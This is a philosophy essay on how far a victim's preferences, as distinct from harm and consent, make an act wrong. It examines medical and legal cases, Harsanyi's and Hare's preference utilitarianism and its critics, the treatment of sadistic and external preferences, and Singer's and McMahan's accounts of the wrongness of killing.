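# The moral status of a victim's preferences: harm, preference violation and what they mean for machines that learn values

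## What a victim's preference is and how it differs from harm

Nearly everyone injured by another person would have preferred not to be. Moral philosophers disagree about what this preference adds to the wrong. Some hold that acting against what a person wants is at least somewhat wrong in itself. Others think the preference matters only because thwarting it makes the person's life go worse. A third group doesn't give the preference or the damage much weight unless the act also violated a right or was done without permission. The disagreement bears on questions such as why killing is wrong and whether a doctor may treat a patient who has refused.

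A stranger punches a man who is walking home and breaks his jaw. The man is worse off, since he is in pain and cannot work for a month. He did not want to be punched. He also did not permit it, which is not quite the same as not wanting it. Almost everyone agrees that the stranger did wrong, but it is much less clear which of these facts makes the punch wrong. We cannot tell from an ordinary assault, because all three are true at once, so we need cases in which only one or two of them are true.

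### Three cases in which the facts separate

Surgeons take a kidney from a healthy volunteer to give to someone else. Ortiz, Marson and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Risk in Kidney Living Donors*, write that the operation inevitably does some damage to the donor's health, at least in the short term. Kidney function settles after about a year at 60 to 65 percent of its earlier level. In the American data they cite, the estimated risk of kidney failure fifteen years after donation is 30.8 per 10,000 donors, compared with 3.9 per 10,000 matched healthy people who did not donate. Massie and colleagues (2024), in *Thirty-Year Trends in Perioperative Mortality Risk for Living Kidney Donors*, counted 36 deaths within 90 days of donation among 164,593 American donors between 1993 and 2022. The rate fell to 0.9 per 10,000 in the last ten of those years. Yet few people think the surgeon wrongs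 the donor, who knew the risks and volunteered. In the studies that Ortiz and colleagues review, 86 to 98 percent of donors said they would donate again.

Even the claim that kidney donors are "worse off" needs qualifying. Donors tend to live longer than the general population, but probably only because doctors screen out unhealthy candidates. The fair comparison is with people who could have donated and did not, and the evidence from that comparison conflicts on long-term mortality. A Norwegian study found that donors had 1.3 times the mortality risk, though its comparison group was younger and smoked less, while an American study found no increase. The setback is also specifically to health, and a mother whose child comes off dialysis may well think that her life as a whole has gone better.

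The reverse case came before the Ontario Court of Appeal in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). A car crash in 1979 had left Georgette Malette unconscious and bleeding heavily. A nurse found a signed card in her purse saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood "under any circumstances". David Shulman, the doctor on duty, knew of the card but transfused her anyway, and he refused to stop when her daughter arrived and objected. Malette made a very good recovery and sued him. The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and from good motives, that the transfusions had caused no bodily harm, and that his treatment "may well have been responsible for saving her life". Both the trial judge and the appeal court still held him liable for battery, the civil wrong of intentionally touching people without their consent in a way that is harmful or offensive to their reasonable sense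 of dignity.

Shulman overrode Malette's preference but left her physically healthier. The case separates preference violation from harm only if harm means harm to her body. She won $20,000 for mental distress, so she did suffer from what he did. Jehovah's Witnesses also believe that accepting blood forfeits resurrection and eternal salvation. If they are right, Shulman may have done her about the worst harm that one person can do another.

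Suppose two people apply for a post, the employer fairly picks the stronger candidate, and the other goes home disappointed. The loser wanted the job and would have been better off with it. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) discusses this sort of loss. Mill observes that whoever succeeds in a crowded profession or a competitive examination gains from the wasted effort and disappointment of others, but "society admits no rights, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to be spared it, unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. His reason is that people in general do better when nobody has to hold back for fear of disappointing a rival. *Competition Wrongs*, an article on harm between competitors, describes how the legal philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Arthur Ripstein reach a similar verdict for a different reason. They hold that the loser had no right to the thing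 lost, as a swimmer has no right to the blue ribbon or a maker of mousetraps to his customers.

| Case | Worse off | Preference violated | Consent given | Wronged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kidney donor | Yes, in health | No | Yes | No |
| Transfusion | Not in body | Yes | No, refused in advance | Yes, in law |
| Job applicant | Yes, compared with winning | Yes | Not to losing | No |

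The last column records the usual verdicts, and a legal verdict for the transfusion. A philosopher who thinks that only well-being matters could dispute some of them. The assault and the lost job match in the first three columns but differ in the last, so even all three facts together don't seem to guarantee a wrong.

*Competition Wrongs* also gives the example of a restaurateur who loses trade when the hotel next door closes. The applicant arguably consented to the risk of losing by applying, but the restaurateur entered no contest, and few people would say that the hotel's owners wronged him. His preference and the applicant's may still count. The applicant's preference may weigh against hiring the rival but be outweighed by the rival's own preference and the employer's need for a competent worker.

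### Preference, desire and choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) characterises a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is an evaluation, not a belief about the facts. It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, unlike the claim that X is simply better than Y. It is comparative because it involves two things, whereas a desire, strictly speaking, has only one object. Logicians write X ≻ Y for strict preference and X ∼ Y for indifference, and they assume that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y does not also strictly prefer Y to X.

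The comparative form is useful in Malette's case. From her refusal alone one might suppose that she wanted to die. Her card, which accepted saline and other substitutes for blood, implies a different ordering:

recovery without blood ≻ death without blood ≻ recovery with blood

Shulman judged that he could not give her the top item in her ordering, and he gave her the bottom one. He had doubts about the ordering, because she might have changed her religion since signing the card, signed it under pressure from her family, or relented on hearing that she was about to die. The court held that nothing in the evidence supported these doubts. They still illustrate a general difficulty, because other people can know a preference only through signs such as cards, words and conduct, which can go out of date.

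Preferences can also conflict within one person. A kidney donor may dread the operation and still want it to go ahead. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2024) defends the view that preferences, at least in economics, are total evaluations, which take into account everything the person considers relevant. On this view, the dread is one consideration among several, and the donor prefers to have the operation. In other cases, there may be no overall preference. Someone may be unable to say whether she would prefer the death of two particular acquaintances or of one particular friend. If she has not ranked these outcomes, a person who brings about either one does not violate a preference between them.

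Economists have sometimes wanted to define preferences without referring to mental states. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining them by choices, so that a person prefers whatever he picks. Most economists did not go that far, and Hausman calls the resulting theory "completely untenable". Whatever its merits for studying shoppers, it fits victims badly. The man with the broken jaw never got to choose whether to be punched, but he clearly preferred not to be.

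Writers on well-being do not distinguish strictly between preference and desire. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), Heathwood gives "preferentism" as another name for the theory.

### Frustration, violation, harm and wrong

*Preference frustration* occurs when what a person prefers does not come about, whatever the cause. Heathwood explains that standard desire theories count a desire as fulfilled if the desired thing happens, even if the person never hears of it. By the same reasoning, a desire can be frustrated without the person noticing. Philosophers disagree about whether unnoticed frustration harms the person. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* contrasts the classical utilitarians, for whom it does not, with the twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare, for whom it does.

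*Preference violation* requires an agent. If lightning burns down the firm before anyone can fill the post, the fire frustrates the applicant's preference, but nobody has violated it. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, similarly held that nature or bad luck can block people's interests, but only human beings can "invade" them. A violation need not leave anyone worse off. Someone can act against people's preferences and still do them good, as Shulman believed he was doing.

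*Well-being* is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the example of a gift to charity to distinguish this from other kinds of value. The gift may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, but whether giving is good for the giver remains an open question. The same question arises about the kidney donor. *Harm*, roughly, is an effect that is bad for a person, though philosophers disagree about whether the effect must be worse than something else and, if so, what.

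To *wrong* someone is to breach a duty owed to that person in particular, which gives them a complaint that others lack. Malette could sue Shulman, but a fellow believer who read about the case and was equally appalled could not.

*Consent* is a person's permission, and it can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. A patient who agrees to an operation, for example, waives the protection against touching that the law of battery would otherwise give. How permission has this power is a large question, but consenting to something is different from wanting it. Answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, the philosopher Sally Haslanger (2008) imagines that Alice desires Bob, who is married, but disapproves of her own desire and so does not consent to sex with him. Haslanger thinks Bob would clearly be wrong to treat her desire as a reason to press on, since respecting people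 involves more than respecting their desires. In the opposite case, Alice does not really want sex with Bob but consents because she fears he will leave her. Haslanger thinks it is then permissible for Bob to go ahead, though arguably the two of them should not.

When a person cannot speak, Haslanger would ask whether she would consent if she could. The Ontario court reasoned similarly that doctors may ordinarily treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without permission, on the assumption that a reasonable person would want the help. Malette's card ruled out that assumption, so Shulman had no authority to transfuse her. The assumption does hold in Mill's example of a man about to step onto a bridge that an onlooker knows is unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill says the onlooker may seize the man without any real infringement of his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the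 river. If the man might fall but is not certain to, Mill would have the onlooker warn him and then let him decide.

An act is *pro tanto* wrong if some consideration counts against it, even if other considerations outweigh that one. The Ontario court accepted that the right to refuse treatment is not absolute, and that the state may sometimes require citizens to undergo medical procedures to remove a threat to public health. Someone who thinks that overriding a refusal is always *pro tanto* wrong can agree, because the refusal still counts against treatment in an epidemic, though the danger to other people may outweigh it.

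### Theories of well-being and theories of wrong

Whether Malette ended up worse off and whether Shulman wronged her are separate questions, though easily confused. The first belongs to a theory of well-being and the second to a theory of right and wrong. According to the encyclopedia's entry on well-being, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so someone can hold very firm views about what is good for people and still forbid anyone to impose it on them. Utilitarians do connect the two theories, because they hold that morality requires only maximising overall well-being.

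*Hedonist* theories identify well-being with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On such a theory, the transfusion was bad for Malette to the extent that it distressed her, and good for her to the extent that the years it gave her were pleasant. If she had never found out about it, it would not have distressed her.

*Preference-based* theories, or desire theories, hold that it is good in itself for people to get what they want and bad in itself for them not to. Most defenders add that stronger desires matter more. On these theories, the transfusion was bad for Malette in one respect from the moment it began, while she was still unconscious, although it may also have served other things she wanted. Many versions count only the desires a person would have if fully informed.

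According to *objective-list* theories, certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. Some philosophers include autonomy, the informed and reflective living of one's own life, on the list. These philosophers can then count overriding a patient's refusal as bad for the patient, even when it benefits the patient's health and does it no harm.

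According to *rights-based* theories, to wrong someone is to breach one of their rights, whether or not the breach does any damage. Shulman could therefore wrong a woman whose life he may have saved. The job applicant suffers damage but has no complaint, because no right was breached. What counts as wronging someone then depends largely on which rights people have and where those rights come from.

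*Contractualist* theories, the best known of which is T. M. Scanlon's, hold that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To apply this test to the transfusion, we imagine a principle that lets doctors save lives by overriding written refusals, then compare the objections of patients like Malette with the objections others could raise to a stricter rule. A patient's strong desire not to receive blood will presumably be among her reasons for rejecting the principle, but it may not be enough to show that her rejection is reasonable.

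## How preference utilitarianism made frustrating a preference wrong, 1955 to 1981

If Malette and her daughter had never found out about the transfusion, many people would still think the doctor had wronged Malette. An older, hedonist kind of utilitarian has trouble agreeing. In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), J. J. C. Smart presents act-utilitarianism as judging an action only by how good or bad its total consequences are. For a hedonist such as Jeremy Bentham, the secret transfusion has no bad consequences for Malette.

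The hedonist can point to side effects, such as the risk that the secret might come out. A doctor who ignores one refusal without being caught may take other patients' refusals less seriously, and rumours of such doctors would frighten people away from hospitals. But most of these harms fall on other people, and Malette's refusal still makes no difference in itself. A trivial case shows the problem more plainly. A lodger reads his landlady's diary while she is out, enjoys it, and puts it back where he found it. If she will never know, the hedonist has to count this as a small gain.

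Preference utilitarians changed what utilitarians add up, holding that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects, weighted by strength. If a lodger reads a landlady's diary and she wanted nobody to read it, her frustrated preference counts against the act whether or not she ever feels anything.

The economist John Harsanyi had reasons for this change that do not depend on secret wrongs. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he argued that people want things in the world as well as pleasant states of mind. They want real success and real love from others, even if an illusion would feel the same. Parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, and their own happiness is secondary. Often the desire comes before the pleasure, as when fans enjoy a victory because they already wanted their team to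 win. Harsanyi also mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly in torment. If people want things beyond their own experience, others can frustrate those wants without affecting that experience.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

By the 1950s many economists had stopped adding up people's welfare. Harsanyi begins *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) by explaining that the idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable and comparable utilities had not survived criticism from Vilfredo Pareto's followers. Abram Bergson had proposed allowing any mathematical function in place of the sum, with its form depending on the values of the person choosing it. Harsanyi restored the sum by deriving it from three conditions that seem to have little to do with addition.

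1. Each person's preferences obey expected utility theory. That is, each person ranks gambles by averaging the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
2. Social preferences, meaning the ranking that a moral observer makes on everyone's behalf, obey expected utility theory too.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent between them.

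From these conditions it follows, leaving aside an arbitrary constant, that

W = Σ aᵢUᵢ

where W is social welfare, Uᵢ is the utility of person i, and aᵢ is a fixed weight for that person.

A small example shows why social value must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Outcome A gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, outcome B gives Ann 0 and Ben 1, and outcome C gives each of them ½. A fair coin toss between A and B gives each an expected utility of ½, the same as C, so both are indifferent between C and the toss. By the third condition, society is indifferent as well. By the second, society values the toss at the average of W(A) and W(B), so W(C) must equal that average. The same reasoning covers every other mixture of outcomes, so W must be linear in the individual utilities, which makes it a weighted sum. Someone who prefers C to the coin toss because it is fairer than leaving Ann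 or Ben with nothing has to reject one of the conditions.

The theorem does not fix the weights. The forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* compares the result to an election in which everyone votes but some people's votes count for more. The third condition, as stated, even permits zero or negative weights, so it does not guarantee that a victim's preference counts in her favour. That guarantee requires something like the strong Pareto principle, stated in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000), which says that if at least one person prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x, then x is socially better. Harsanyi thought that a rational observer would weigh everyone equally. He imagined the observer facing an equal chance of landing in anybody's place, a gamble whose value is the mean of everyone's utilities.

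Equal weights mean little until different people's utilities are on a common scale, which the theorem does not supply. If we double the numbers in Ann's utility function and halve her weight, every social ranking stays the same. A critic may also doubt that a function built from someone's attitude to gambles measures how strongly they want things.

If we accept the scale and give everyone a weight of 1, an act that lowers its victim's utility by v and raises everyone else's by a total of g changes social welfare by g − v. If reading the diary lowers the landlady's utility by 10 and raises the lodger's by 2, the change is −8, and he ought not to read it. The landlady's loss counts even if nobody finds out or feels bad. To that extent, the theory makes acting against a preference wrong in itself, or at least makes it count against the act every time.

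But the victim's preference is only one term in a sum, so she has no veto. If reading the diary were worth 11 to the lodger, then on this view he ought to read it. The unsuccessful job applicant and the man with the broken jaw both enter the formula as negative numbers, and their cases can differ only in the size of the numbers on each side. The formula has no equivalent of the power to refuse that the Ontario court recognised in Malette.

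Harsanyi weakened the victim's position further because he did not want to count every preference as it stands. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than A. Harsanyi thinks ethics should count Ron's *informed* preference, the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, which is a preference for A. This seems sensible for Ron but is more awkward for Malette. If her beliefs about blood and salvation are false, and if she would have accepted the transfusion on learning this, then Shulman gave her what she had an informed preference for. Her card would matter only as evidence, possibly poor evidence, of what she would have wanted. People outside economics also use Harsanyi's sum, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

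### Hare and the bicycle

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher whose ideas Peter Singer later applied to killing, reached much the same sum by thinking about the word "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* recounts an early version of the argument from *Freedom and Reason* (1963). A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B merely wants to imprison A, there may be no argument to offer him. But if he claims that he *ought* to, he accepts a principle under which C should imprison him too, and he is unlikely to want that. Hare thought the argument still worked if B had no debts, because the principle also covers the imaginary case where B is in A's position.

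Hare conceded in 1963 that a fanatic could escape his argument, because someone who sincerely believes that debtors deserve a hard time might accept prison for himself. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he tried to solve this problem by counting the strength of everyone's preferences and treating the fanatic's ideal as one more preference, with no special authority over other people's.

1. A moral "ought" prescribes an action for every situation of the same general kind, whoever occupies which role in it.
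2. If I fully represent to myself what it is like to be in the victim's position, with the victim's desires, I acquire an equally strong preference about what should happen to me in that position.
3. The conflict between the victim and me is now a conflict between two preferences of my own.
4. I settle it as I would settle any conflict among my preferences, and the stronger one wins.

Hare's example is a motorist who wants to move someone else's bicycle so that he can park his car. The owner mildly dislikes people moving it. Suppose the motorist's preference has a strength of 5 and the cyclist's a strength of 2. If the motorist says that he ought to move the bicycle, he is prescribing that someone do the same to him if he were the cyclist. He must imagine being in the cyclist's position with the cyclist's attitude, rather than with his own indifference to bicycles. Hare thinks that he then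 acquires an aversion of strength 2 to anybody moving the bicycle in that situation. He decides as if the bicycle were his own, and moving it were a slight nuisance but leaving it a great one. His preference for moving it is stronger than the aversion, so he ought to move it, but he ought not to if the cyclist's aversion had a strength of 6.

The cyclist's preference weighs against the motorist even if the cyclist would not suffer and has no right to the parking space. It does so because a motorist who understands the preference and wants to make a moral judgement is supposed to end up sharing it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare accepted that anyone can avoid the constraints of morality by declining to make moral judgements.

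### Does understanding a preference make one share it?

Much of the criticism targets the claim that understanding the victim's preference gives the agent an equal preference about being in the victim's place. Allan Gibbard called this principle Conditional Reflection. Hare thought it was true because of what "I" means: to call somebody "I", even in imagination, is already to side with that person's preferences.

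Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, offers a counterexample. If I had a sadistic character, I would want to hurt people, but I can know this without now wanting to hurt people should I become a sadist. Rabinowicz suggests that the principle needs qualifying, and that it may be a requirement of rationality on well-integrated people rather than a truth about the word "I". The qualification is reasonable, but it creates a problem for victims. If the agent may refuse to take on preferences he judges corrupt, his judgement determines which of the victim's preferences count. A doctor who believed that Malette's religion had warped her judgement could disregard her refusal and still believe he had put himself in her position.

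Hare's argument must also establish how strongly imagining myself as someone else commits me to what that person wants. Napoleon badly wanted to win at Waterloo. If saying "if I were Napoleon" commits me fully to what he wanted, I cannot prescribe that men like Napoleon lose their battles, because my prescription would cover the case in which I am Napoleon, and there I would oppose it. Nobody could then prescribe anything that somebody else opposed. Hare needs a weaker commitment, one that gives Napoleon's preference the same weight as any other preference of equal strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions whether the logic of "ought" and "I" could establish a commitment of exactly that strength.

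The argument also has a gap after the agent has acquired the victim's preference. The motorist now wants to move the bicycle in the actual situation, and wants it not to be moved in an imaginary situation where he is the cyclist. These preferences do not conflict, because they concern different situations. Moving the bicycle satisfies the first and does not frustrate the second, because he is not in fact the cyclist. Rabinowicz calls this the No-Conflict Problem.

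Hare answers that the motorist needs one prescription to cover both situations. The motorist tries extending his own preference to the imaginary case, where its strength of 5 outweighs the opposing preference's strength of 2. This method works for two people but fails for three. In Rabinowicz's example, a teacher has a preference of strength 4 for cycling to a meeting, while the two students waiting for him want him to drive, with strengths 3 and 2. Under preference utilitarianism he should drive, since 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. But when he extends his preference to each student's position separately, it outweighs the 3 in the first and the 2 in the second. The students' preferences are never added together, so he cycles.

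Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg tried to repair this by listing the teacher's acquired preferences as (+4, −3, −2) and asking which uniform list (x, x, x) is closest to it. If we measure distance in the usual geometrical way, by adding the squared differences, x is the average, −⅓, so the teacher should drive, as preference utilitarians think. But other measures of distance give other answers, and Rabinowicz admits that he cannot explain why the usual one should be the one that leads to utilitarianism.

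A second repair, which Rabinowicz credits to Daniel Elstein, bears more directly on what a victim's preference contributes to a wrong. The teacher turns each preference into a separate moral prescription covering all three situations. He then weighs the prescription to cycle, which has strength 4, against the two not to, which have strengths 3 and 2. Each is only a *pro tanto* ought, so if the students' preferences had been weaker and the teacher had rightly cycled, keeping them waiting would still have been wrong in one respect. Hare seems never to have considered oughts of this kind. Rabinowicz finds this version closer to Hare, but he does not know what entitles the teacher to turn a mere preference into a moral prescription.

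Zeno Vendler thought that the No-Conflict Problem was an illusion. On his view, imagining being the cyclist is imagining the same situation from another perspective, so both preferences concern the same bicycle and do conflict. Rabinowicz replies that this creates a problem for Conditional Reflection, which is plausible because people care about themselves, even in circumstances they may never meet. If the person in the imagined situation is the cyclist, the motorist's self-concern does not extend to him, and the motorist has no reason to acquire his preference. Hare seems to need the imagined cyclist to be the motorist, so that the motorist cares about him, and also to be someone else, so that their preferences conflict.

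So the argument probably does not prove preference utilitarianism. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, reaches a similar conclusion, endorsing a restricted version of the argument that does not lead to utilitarianism on its own but places important constraints on moral judgements. That seems about right. A person who says that he ought to do something to a victim has to be prepared to hold the same view from the victim's side, and this rules out much special pleading. Adding and subtracting people's preferences requires further premises, including that everyone's preferences have strengths on one scale. Rabinowicz calls this premise highly contentious but grants it for the sake of argument.

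### A hundred and one onlookers

Preference utilitarianism counts cruel preferences in its sum along with all the others. Suppose a victim wants a crowd not to hurt her, with strength 100. Each of the 101 people in the crowd wants someone to hurt her, with strength 1, and nobody else is affected. Hurting her gives a sum of 101 − 100 = +1, so preference utilitarianism requires it.

Bernard Williams made a similar objection in his half of the 1973 book. As Chang describes it, Williams imagined an intolerant majority who find it very disagreeable merely to know that a small minority lives among them. If the prejudice were strong enough and the minority small enough, a utilitarian might have to favour removing the minority. Chang also discusses two cases from the economist Amartya Sen. In the first, the government takes money from a rich person and gives it to a poor one. In the second, it lets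 the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Sen sets the numbers so that each person has the same utility in both cases, which means a theory based only on utilities cannot distinguish the taxation from the torture.

Hedonists face this objection too, but they have a reply that preference utilitarians lack. If only the onlookers' pleasure mattered, a convincing performance by an actress would do as well as real cruelty. On Harsanyi's view, people want the real thing, and the onlookers may want real cruelty. If a preference is satisfied whenever what someone wants comes about, the onlookers' preferences count in favour of hurting the victim even if they never see it or learn of it.

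Rabinowicz and Strömberg's repair of Hare gives the same verdict as the sum, since the average of one preference of −100 and 101 preferences of +1 is 1/102. The verdict depends on how distance is measured. If we add up the differences without squaring them, the closest uniform preference is the median, +1, and two onlookers would be enough to defeat any victim, however strong the victim's preference. If we look only at the largest difference, the closest value is midway between the extremes, at −49.5, and the victim wins against a crowd of any size. But this measure would also let one bigot with a preference of strength 100 stop 101 people from doing something harmless that each of them wants a little.

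The onlookers might be sadistic or spiteful. *Sadism* here means wanting someone to suffer, and *spite* means wanting someone's preferences frustrated, whether or not this causes suffering. The two usually go together because most people prefer not to suffer, but Tomasik (2006) describes an exception in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*. A pig's one overriding desire is for somebody to torture it brutally, and that desire only grows stronger during the agony. A sadist would torture the pig, while a purely spiteful person would leave it in comfort. In the opposite case, an enemy of Malette's arranges for her to have a transfusion under anaesthetic and keeps it secret, caring only that she gets what she had refused. A hedonist would find no victim there. A preference utilitarian would, but would also count the enemy's satisfaction in favour of the act.

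Spite makes the sum of satisfied preferences peculiar in another way. If two people each want only that the other's wish go unfulfilled, exactly one of them gets his wish, but no further fact about the world settles which. Whether someone is suffering, by contrast, is a fact independent of what a sadist wants.

### Which preferences to leave out

A sadist may have all his facts right, so counting only informed preferences does not solve the problem. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi therefore added a separate rule that excluded clearly antisocial preferences from the social sum, including those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian concern for others rests on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person does not oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else. Under this rule, the 101 onlookers' preferences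 count for nothing, so the sum is −100 and the cruelty is wrong.

This result is hard to object to, but Harsanyi's rule also excludes some of the victim's preferences. The man with the broken jaw may want the stranger to suffer in prison, and if he wants this out of resentment, the rule excludes his wish. Some people will think it should. Others will say that a victim's wish to see an attacker suffer should count even though the crowd's should not, but they then need a theory of who deserves what, which utilitarians had hoped to do without.

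Excluding malicious preferences is also hard to reconcile with Harsanyi's own theorem. Suppose a rich man pays a poorer man £1,000 for permission to humiliate him in private. The fee exactly makes up for the humiliation, and the rich man's malicious satisfaction exactly makes up for the fee, so both men are indifferent between going ahead and not. By the third condition, society should be indifferent too. But if we exclude the rich man's malice, only his £1,000 loss remains on his side, so the sum falls and society is no longer indifferent. Harsanyi could reply that the theorem applies only to preferences from which we have already removed the malice. In that case the theorem doesn't help us decide what to remove, and we have to decide on the basis of goodwill alone.

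Chang, who also wants to exclude malicious and racist satisfactions, suggests that a theory can handle the conflict by including principles of fairness but giving priority to the Pareto principle. Fairness then applies only when people's preferences conflict and somebody is willing to invoke it. This would let the two men go ahead with the humiliation if both wanted to. The victim of the 101 onlookers does object, so their malice gets no weight against her. Her preference therefore adds −100 to the sum, and her objection also triggers the protection.

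Ronald Dworkin instead distinguished *personal* preferences, about what I do or get, from *external* preferences, about what other people do or get, according to a BLTC Research summary of his *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). My wish to be rich should count, but not my wish that you be poor, because counting that would give me a say over your share as well as my own. Dworkin called this double counting. The onlookers' preferences are about what happens to the victim, so they can be excluded without judging whether they are malicious.

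A utilitarian can answer that this is not double counting, because the onlooker's preference about the victim and the victim's own preference are separate, and each counts once. I think equality is a better argument for Dworkin's rule. If the sum includes external preferences, how much a person's fate matters depends on how popular she is, and a woman whom 101 people despise starts at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with her own needs.

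Dworkin's rule excludes kindly preferences as well as cruel ones, because both are about what happens to somebody else. It would exclude a mother's wish that her child recover, and the objection that Malette's daughter made at the hospital. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng accepts this consequence and argues strongly that social evaluation should ignore both altruistic and malicious concern for other people's welfare, except for its effect on the person's own feelings. A mother's grief would presumably still count. Ignoring such concern has some appeal when two patients need the same kidney and only one of them has fifty devoted friends. But it is strange for a theory that began with the claim that people want more than their own happiness to discard so much of what they want. The rule may not even exclude the onlookers' preferences, since they could say that they want an afternoon's entertainment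 for themselves. To exclude that, we would have to check whether personal preferences rest on external ones, and it is not obvious where to stop.

Hare could not easily exclude cruel or external preferences. If putting myself in someone's place means taking on that person's preferences, I seem to take on the cruel and external ones too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers narrower readings of "I", such as one that keeps the pharaoh Cheops's desire for a grand funeral for himself but drops his desires about matters that do not involve him. But Hare wanted to derive his ethics from the logic of moral words, and it would be odd if that logic happened to exclude just the preferences he found inconvenient. He left the matter partly open in *Moral Thinking* but inclined towards giving weight to all preferences.

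Hare defended his view by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the *critical* level, someone with full information and unlimited time weighs every preference. At the *intuitive* level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as that cruelty is wrong, and feel bad about breaking them. Someone thinking critically chooses these principles by what happens when real people accept them, rather than what would happen if people followed them perfectly. A rule that allowed adultery when a marriage is already breaking up might do more good than a flat prohibition if everyone applied it honestly, but because people deceive themselves, the prohibition may do more good in practice. Similarly, Hare would want people to grow up unable to contemplate hurting the victim for the crowd's satisfaction, and to refuse without weighing the preferences involved.

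Hare conceded, in a passage Chang quotes, that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, it ought to be satisfied. He thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had such a desire, and he considered it a trick to test a moral theory on fantastic cases. Chang replies that the desires need not be fantastic, because we can keep their strength the same and increase the number of people who have them. This seems right. Each of the 101 onlookers has a weak preference, and a football stadium holds several hundred times as many people. Hare can still say that we rarely meet such cases, and that a person who thinks he has met one is probably mistaken, but this makes the wrongness of the cruelty depend on how many people are watching.

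Williams had another objection. Someone who recoils from cruelty sees the victim's suffering as a reason that the crowd's wishes cannot weaken. She cannot easily keep seeing it that way while believing that only total preference satisfaction matters and that her revulsion is a useful means to it. Hare compared her to a military commander, who can keep tactical details, the aim of victory and the principles of war in mind at once. The comparison works for rules of thumb, which a commander will drop once they stop serving the aim, but Hare wanted moral principles to have a stronger hold, so that people feel compunction even when they break one for good reasons. If her revulsion has that hold, she will refuse to hurt the victim even when she knows that the crowd is large enough for its preferences to outweigh the victim's, and her refusal will be wrong by Hare's critical standard.

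## Killing someone who wants to live, 1973 to 2025

Peter Singer, whose mentor at Oxford was Hare, applied preference utilitarianism to killing in *Practical Ethics* (1979), a textbook he revised in 1993 and 2011. Killing is a hard test for any theory that explains a wrong by the victim's preference. The landlady whose lodger reads her diary still has the wishes he went against, even if she never learns of it. If someone kills her painlessly in her sleep, she feels nothing, and afterwards she has no wishes and cannot be dissatisfied with what happened.

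Nearly everyone thinks it is seriously wrong to kill someone who wants to live, but it is hard to explain why. Ebert (2016), in *The Wrongness of Killing*, quotes the philosopher Fred Feldman, who called the lack of a satisfactory explanation "one of the most notorious scandals of moral philosophy". Singer argued that such a killing is wrong because the victim wanted to go on living.

### Desires that give a reason to stay alive

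Bernard Williams connected death with desire in *The Makropulos Case* (1973), an essay on whether it would be good to live for ever. McMahan (1992), in *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, quotes the core of Williams's argument, which is that anyone who wants something has a reason to resist whatever would stop them getting it, and death stops people getting much of what they want.

Some desires give a person no reason to stay alive. A man with an itch wants to scratch it, but he would be just as happy if the itch went away. Williams called these desires *conditional*, because they matter only if the person is going to be alive to have them. *Categorical* desires do give a person a reason to stay alive. If the man wants to finish a book or see his children grow up, losing the wish is no substitute for getting what he wants. McMahan uses the distinction to state what he calls the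 desire-based account, which holds that death is bad for people entirely because it keeps their categorical desires about their own lives from being satisfied. He also assumes that killing is usually more wrong when death is worse for the victim, though other things, such as the killer's intentions, can add to the wrong.

Singer relied on a more general desire, the desire to go on living. In *Practical Ethics* he wrote that "an action contrary to the preference of any being is wrong" unless contrary preferences outweigh it. Pauer-Studer, in *Peter Singer on Euthanasia*, sets out the argument in four steps:

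1. An action is wrong if it thwarts a being's preference.
2. The preference that matters in killing is the desire to live.
3. Killing a being that has this desire thwarts it.
4. So it is wrong to kill such a being.

The first step leaves out Singer's proviso about contrary preferences. With it, the argument shows only that killing is *pro tanto* wrong. R. G. Frey, another philosopher with utilitarian sympathies, pressed the point by enlarging the hostile crowd to millions of people who come to want somebody dead. In *Taking Life*, an online discussion with his critics, Singer (2011) answered much as Hare had, saying that even a sadist's desires count at the most fundamental level, but that our laws and everyday decisions should give them no weight.

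The strength of a victim's desire to live also seems a poor measure of how much the victim loses. McMahan imagines two people who want to live equally strongly. The first has children to raise and a book to finish. The second is old and very ill, has few other desires, knows that most of them are hopeless, and clings to life because the thought of not existing terrifies him. If the strength of the desire to live determined how bad death was, the two deaths would be equally bad, but McMahan thinks the first is clearly worse. He still thinks that the old man's wish to go on living makes his death worse for him, apart from anything else he might lose, though not much worse.

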